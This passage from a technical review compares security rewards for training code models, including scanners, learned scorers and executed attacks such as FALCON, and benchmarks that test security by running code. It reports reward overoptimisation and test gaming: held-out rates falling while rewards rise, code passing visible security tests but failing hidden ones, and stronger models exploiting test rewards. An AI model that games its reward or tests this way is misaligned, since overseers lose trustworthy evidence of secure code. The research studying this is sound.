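PurpCode offers a better test because Liu and colleagues evaluated it with CodeGuru, another scanner and tests. The table shows a 14B model before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The first three rows give the share of answers the scanner counted as secure, and the last gives the joint rate.

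| Benchmark and judge | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Prompts from rival university teams, CodeGuru | 47.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| CodeLMSec, CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval in Python, tests | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Reinforcement learning raised every scanner score, including the one from CodeQL, which was not used in the reward. The joint rate on the Python part of CWEval rose only from 48% to 52%, a difference of one task out of 25. This looks like overoptimisation, but with so few tasks, a real improvement of ten points could easily go unnoticed. The results could also differ because the benchmarks contain different tasks and only CWEval requires the code to work.

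The CodeQL score needs such a check because a model that has lost much of its ability to write working code can score almost as high as one that has kept it. The same 14B model trained with SafeCoder scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, close to PurpCode's 98.4%, but it scored 20% on CWEval, less than half of PurpCode's rate.

SecCoderX's gains also shrink for two of the three models when tests replace a scanner. Its main measure counts only secure programs and gives partial credit for function. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this measure rose by 5.3 points on CyberSecEval, where a scanner judged security and a language model judged function, but by only 1.4 points on CWEval, which uses tests. The 3B model gained 3.0 points on CyberSecEval and 3.9 on CWEval, while CodeLlama-7B gained 4.9 on the first and lost 0.9 on the second. The paper's headline improvement of about 10% is relative. For the 7B Qwen model,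 it means a rise from 32.5% to 35.8% across the two benchmarks.

### Training rewards compared on held-out tests

The most direct evidence on overoptimisation comes from Le and colleagues, who trained the same models with different security rewards and evaluated them with the same hidden tests. They used Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and 7B, and followed REAL's split of SecCodePLT+ into 655 training tasks and 164 held-out tasks. Each reward weighted function and security equally (λ = 0.5), and only the security term differed. The held-out score was the share of solutions that passed both the benchmark's unit tests and its security tests.

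One security term was REAL's detector. Another was SecCodePRM, a learned scorer that Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SecCodePRM*. A static analyser contributes to it indirectly, because its training labels come from tools such as CodeQL as well as from human experts. The scorer divides a program into blocks and gives each a score between −1 (vulnerable) and 1 (secure). It then takes a weighted average in which the riskiest blocks count most:

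$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

With τ = 1, a program whose blocks score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8 gets −0.35, where a plain average would give 0.33. The weighting makes it hard to hide one dangerous block among many harmless ones. However, deleting the dangerous block would raise the score to 0.9, even if the task required that block.

Yu and colleagues looked for shortcuts that the scorer might learn. They excluded two of the datasets they considered because vulnerable examples were up to three times as long as secure ones, so a scorer could have done well on them using length alone. Using such a scorer as a reward would have trained models to write short programs.

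Le and colleagues' third signal was FALCON, which attacks the running program. They also tested each pair of signals by averaging the two scores, for six rewards in total. They trained each model three times with each reward, using different random seeds. The table shows the held-out joint rates for the three single rewards and for the pair without FALCON.

| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
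|---|---|---|
| REAL's detector | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Average of REAL's detector and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |

All six training rewards rose steadily, so every run would have looked successful from the reward curves alone. But for the 3B model, the held-out joint rate eventually fell with REAL's detector and with SecCodePRM while the rewards kept rising, which Le and colleagues describe as consistent with overoptimisation. For the 7B model, they report that these two rewards gave a lower joint rate than FALCON but no decline, so the evidence of overoptimisation is weaker.

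SecCodePRM had done much better at judging finished code, with 96.8% accuracy on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul. Yu and colleagues also reported a 13% improvement in the joint rate on CWEval when they used it to choose among up to 20 programs per task. But choosing among programs does not change how the model writes them. In Le and colleagues' experiment, each model wrote 400 programs per training task, eight in each of 50 passes, and every update moved it towards code that the scorer rated higher. The tasks were also in Python, while much of SecCodePRM's training data was in C and C++. High accuracy on a fixed set of programs is therefore poor evidence that a scorer will work well as a training reward.

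Averaging REAL's detector with SecCodePRM gave slightly lower joint rates than REAL's detector alone. If only one of the two wrongly scores a program as secure, the average still gives that program half of the security reward. Earlier work found that combining several reward models cautiously can reduce overoptimisation. One cautious rule is to use the lower of the two scores, but this was not among the six rewards.

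### What the training results leave open

The low joint rates may still be an improvement on the models before training. Le and colleagues' text gives no joint rates for the untrained models, but Yao and colleagues report that the untrained 3B and 7B models passed all unit tests on 28.0% and 29.9% of the same 164 tasks. The joint rate cannot exceed the share of programs that work, by any measure of security. If the two studies used the same versions and prompts, training with REAL's detector therefore raised the joint rate by at least 10 points for the 3B model and 27 points for the 7B model. With SecCodePRM, the minimum gain for the 3B model is only about one point.

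The security rewards may have contributed little to those gains. Half of each reward came from unit tests, and Yao and colleagues found that training on tests alone raised the share of the 7B model's programs that worked from 29.9% to 78.0%. None of the six rewards used tests alone, so the experiment cannot show how much REAL's detector or SecCodePRM added.

The decline in the 3B model also has more than one possible explanation. The rewards were measured on the training tasks and the joint rates on held-out ones, so after 50 passes the model may have partly memorised the training tasks. Memorisation alone would not explain why FALCON held up better on the same schedule. Even if the security signal caused the decline, the joint rate cannot show how. The model may have moved to weaknesses that the signal doesn't detect, dropped risky features or written more programs that fail their tests.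 Measuring function and security separately, and reading programs from before and after the decline, would help to distinguish these.

Le and colleagues also designed the winning signal themselves. FALCON and the held-out security tests both observe a running program, so they may share strengths that REAL's detector lacks. Both models are small and date from 2024. A more capable model might more easily write secure code, or more easily write insecure code that the scanner misses, and this experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

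## Checking security by running the code

Unlike an alert, a successful attack on a running program is direct evidence of a weakness. FALCON, the reward that held up best in Le and colleagues' training experiment, relies on such attacks. But running code only shows how it responds to the inputs tested, and the people or models who write the tests also make mistakes.

### How FALCON judges a program

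FALCON separates the search for attacks from the judgement of their results. For a function such as `look_up`, it works as follows:

1. A language model, called the attacker, reads the task and the program and writes up to ten short scripts, or probes. Each probe calls the function with hostile input, such as a host name with an extra command attached. It does not state what a secure program should do in response.
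2. FALCON runs each probe in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records return values, errors and side effects. If the program tries to start another program or use the network, FALCON intercepts the call and records its arguments.
3. A verifier judges each recording. It first checks for crashes, then applies 21 fixed detectors for signs of an exploited weakness. For `look_up`, the command-injection detector should find the hostile text inside a shell command.
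4. A language model judges any recording that the fixed stages cannot settle. It sees the recording and the task, but not the code.

FALCON labels the program insecure after one recorded violation. If no probe produces valid evidence, the result is "no evidence" instead of "secure".

The attacker can also produce misleading evidence. A probe might replace the function it is meant to test, or read a secret file itself and then report a leak. FALCON therefore rejects some probes before running them and, after running the rest, discards evidence it cannot trace to the program under test. In six set-ups with coding agents, these checks removed 11.4% of 24,515 probes.

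FALCON leaves out the model judge during training. A program loses its security reward only if it crashes or a fixed detector finds a violation in a recording. Le and colleagues chose this rule because repeated false alarms would penalise correct code and push the model towards overcautious programs that do less.

The rule misses more weaknesses but raises fewer false alarms. A program with a weakness that no probe triggers earns the full security reward, as it would if a scanner missed the weakness. A program that does nothing also earns the full security reward, so discouraging empty code is left to the unit tests. To save time, Le and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, write the probes once, based on solutions from the untrained model, and reused them throughout training. A model could therefore learn to write code that withstands those attacks but remains vulnerable to others.

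### The verifier's accuracy on known attacks

Le and colleagues tested the verifier on code that three OpenAI models wrote for CWEval, a benchmark with its own security tests. About half of the cases were insecure.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash check only | 68.3% | 2.2% | 83.1% |
| Crash check and fixed detectors | 97.4% | 2.3% | 97.5% |
| The same, with GPT-5-mini for unclear cases | 99.8% | 2.7% | 98.7% |
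| GPT-5.2 judging every recording | 99.8% | 23.9% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash reading the code | 73.1% | 37.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5-mini reading the code | 70.1% | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| CodeQL reading the code | 33.6% | 18.0% | 56.7% |

The comparison with CodeQL is uneven. Le and colleagues gave the verifier inputs from CWEval already known to test the weakness, while CodeQL had only the code and had to determine whether any input could cause harm. This design was reasonable because, if FALCON had chosen its own attacks, a disagreement with CWEval could have meant either an error by the verifier or a vulnerability that CWEval's tests had missed. But the 97.5% measures only how well the verifier judges the result of a suitable attack, and FALCON must also find that attack.

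GPT-5.2 was right far more often about recordings (88.0%) than about code (61.2%), but the same caution applies. Information about what the program did probably helped, but each recording also contained a suitable attack that GPT-5.2 would otherwise have had to come up with.

The crash check's recall is surprisingly high, given that more than half of CWEval's tasks are in Go, JavaScript or Python, where memory errors are rare. Many weaknesses, such as SQL injection, also do not normally crash a program. Le and colleagues do not explain the high recall.

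In a separate experiment, the share of programs that FALCON flagged depended heavily on the attacker model and the number of probes. When GPT-5.4 attacked its own code on CWEval, FALCON flagged 20% of the programs with one probe per task, 36% with five to ten probes and 40% with ten to twenty. With the smaller model GPT-OSS-20B as the attacker, the share never exceeded 17%. In the repair experiment, about 38% of GPT-5.4's first drafts failed CWEval's tests of function or security. That is close to the share FALCON flagged with five or more probes, but nobody checked whether they were the same programs. The totals could be close even if the programs differed, since Semgrep's total was also nearly right although it misjudged hundreds of individual programs.

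False alarms accumulate with more probes, because a single one is enough to flag a program. If the verifier wrongly flags 2.33% of harmless recordings and its errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a secure program after seven probes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0233)^7 \approx 15\%$$

That is a little below CodeQL's 18%. The true figure is probably lower, because errors on the same program are unlikely to be independent. But the 2.3% in the table is not a rate per program.

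FALCON's results in the repair loop are therefore better evidence of its value than the verifier table. It reported a gain of 33.3 percentage points in the loop, and the joint rate on hidden tests rose by 25.2 points. The gains were much smaller on SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks in real Python projects. The share of tasks that met the benchmark's security criteria rose by three to five points for each of four models, to 25% at most.

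### Why one executed signal might help

Le and colleagues also trained models on the average of FALCON's score and another security score. The table shows the joint rates on held-out tasks.

| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON alone | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's detector | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Each pair did better than either of its parts alone at both model sizes, whereas averaging REAL's detector with SecCodePRM did slightly worse than REAL's detector alone. The better reward to combine with FALCON differed between the two models, but with only three training runs per reward, that difference may be due to chance.

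Research on combining reward models suggests an explanation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that combining several models reduces the exploitation of their errors but does not end it, because the models make similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that averaging removes independent errors but keeps any bias that the scores share. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), shared errors matter only if they vary between answers to the same prompt, because an error that raises every answer's score equally doesn't change which answer wins.

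Suppose a program works but has a weakness that both REAL's detector and SecCodePRM miss, so both give it a security score of 1. If function and security are weighted equally, the program earns a total reward of 1.0, the same as a secure one. If FALCON replaces one of the two scores and a probe triggers the weakness, the average security score falls to 0.5 and the total reward to 0.75. Averaging with the other score reduces the penalty but cannot remove it, so training now favours the secure program. When no probe triggers a weakness, the other score may still be lower for the insecure program.

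REAL's detector and SecCodePRM may well make some of the same errors, because both assess source code and some of SecCodePRM's training labels came from static analysers. But Le and colleagues did not measure how often the two were wrong about the same programs. The similarity between FALCON and the held-out tests is one possible explanation. Another is that models trained with FALCON in the reward stayed closer to their original behaviour, which may have given them less opportunity to exploit errors in the other score.

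### Errors in tests

Newer benchmarks increasingly test security by running code. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, present 98 test cases based on vulnerabilities in Alibaba's software, covering 22 CWE types and five languages. A program must first pass functional tests, and the model gets up to three chances to repair it if it fails. Programs that pass then go through security tests that try to attack them. Chen and colleagues caution that a program that passes the security tests may still be open to other attacks.

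One published task, very similar to `look_up`, is to write a Go function that measures a computer's response time with the `ping` command. The security tests attach extra commands to the host name in at least seven ways and check whether any of those commands created a file. A successful attack is strong evidence that the function is vulnerable to command injection, and if every attack fails, that is reasonable evidence that it isn't.

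The functional tests for the same case are weaker. One fails the program if the average response from a particular server takes longer than 10 milliseconds, so correct code could fail on a machine far from that server. The tests also allow errors, presumably because `ping` may not work in a sandbox. A function that starts `ping` safely but always returns an error would apparently pass all three, and the benchmark would count it as both working and secure.

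Tests can also reject code because its security checks are stricter than the task requires. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gave a model security requirements from his own manual before it wrote applications for 28 BaxBench scenarios. The share of working applications that withstood the attacks rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. In four of the six scenarios where the requirements led to a new failure, the code was stricter than the task required. For example, one application required passwords of at least eight characters, so it failed a test that tried to register a user with the password `pass1`.

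BaxBench's attacks can miss weaknesses too, because each scenario has only one to four security tests. Farinha found a different problem in DualGauge, a benchmark where a language model judges the test results. Two programs had passed every security test without running, because the judge had read their code instead. Farinha was evaluating his own tool and classified the failures alone, but others can check these individual tests.

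Some tests that were supposed to check a program's behaviour have been simple scanners. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) drew partly on an existing collection of vulnerabilities with tests. Five security experts found that many of those tests examined the source text, so a program could sometimes pass without any change in its behaviour. The experts rewrote the tests as attacks on the running program. Each new security test had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one.

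The benchmark has 450 tasks from 150 vulnerabilities. The best of six coding agents, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code for 25.1% of them. Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, so this figure doesn't apply to everyday code. The benchmark also shows that tests can detect weaknesses for which a general scanner rule is hard to write. Leaks of confidential data are an example, because a scanner usually has no information about which data are confidential. In tasks where the program must not reveal certain data, fewer than 1% of attempts were both working and secure.

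### When a model can see the tests

A model that receives test results can write code that passes the tests without being more secure in general, just as it can write code that avoids a scanner's alerts without being more secure. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by splitting the tests for 31 tasks into visible and hidden sets. The hidden tests used different kinds of attack from the visible ones, not just different values.

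When the models saw no tests, 213 of their programs passed the visible tests, and 12 of these (5.6%) failed the hidden ones. When the prompt included the visible tests, 389 programs passed them, and 73 of these (18.8%) failed the hidden ones. The number that passed both sets rose from 201 to 316, so showing the tests seems to have helped, but passing the visible tests became less reliable evidence of security. With so few tasks, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant.

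More rounds of repair do not help once a program passes all the visible tests. In one set-up, all 55 programs passed them on the first attempt, so the model received no feedback, although the published rates imply that ten of the programs failed the hidden tests. Training on tests has a similar limit. According to *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), stronger models still find ways to exploit tests used as coding rewards, and no fixed reward stays effective as models improve.

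### What scanners still do better

Some weaknesses, such as a password written into the source code, have no visible effect when a program runs. FALCON's hand-written detectors cover 33 CWE types, but not hard-coded passwords or predictable random numbers. The model judge is given only recordings, so it would miss a hard-coded password unless the program revealed it. SecCodeBench-V2 uses a panel of language models to judge hard-coded secrets, weak cryptography and information leaks, which brings back the errors of judging code by reading it. A scanner can often find a hard-coded password with a simple rule.

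Scanners also check code that no test reaches. If a program calls `look_up` only after another lookup has failed, a test must make the first lookup fail to run the dangerous line, while a scanner checks that line along with the rest of the file. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a scanner needs neither test inputs nor a working environment, so developers can use it early.

Scanners are also faster. In Pourleyli and colleagues' study, scanning took 77 seconds, while the model's work took almost 29 hours, and the model still could not judge 46 of the 394 suspected weaknesses under the available conditions. Scanners with fixed rules should also raise the same alerts whenever the version, rules and code are the same, whereas a model may write different attacks each time. This consistency makes it easier to tell whether a change in the results comes from the code.

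Static analysis and running the code can work together. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that tries to turn a static finding into a working attack, which it can repeat after the repair. The attack has three possible outcomes: reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. The inconclusive outcome is important because, without it, a broken test environment could make a failed repair look successful.

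Attacking only the programs that a scanner flags would remove many false alarms, but it could not find the insecure programs that the scanner missed. CodeQL missed about two thirds of the insecure programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's sample. To find those, researchers would have to attack some of the programs that CodeQL passed.
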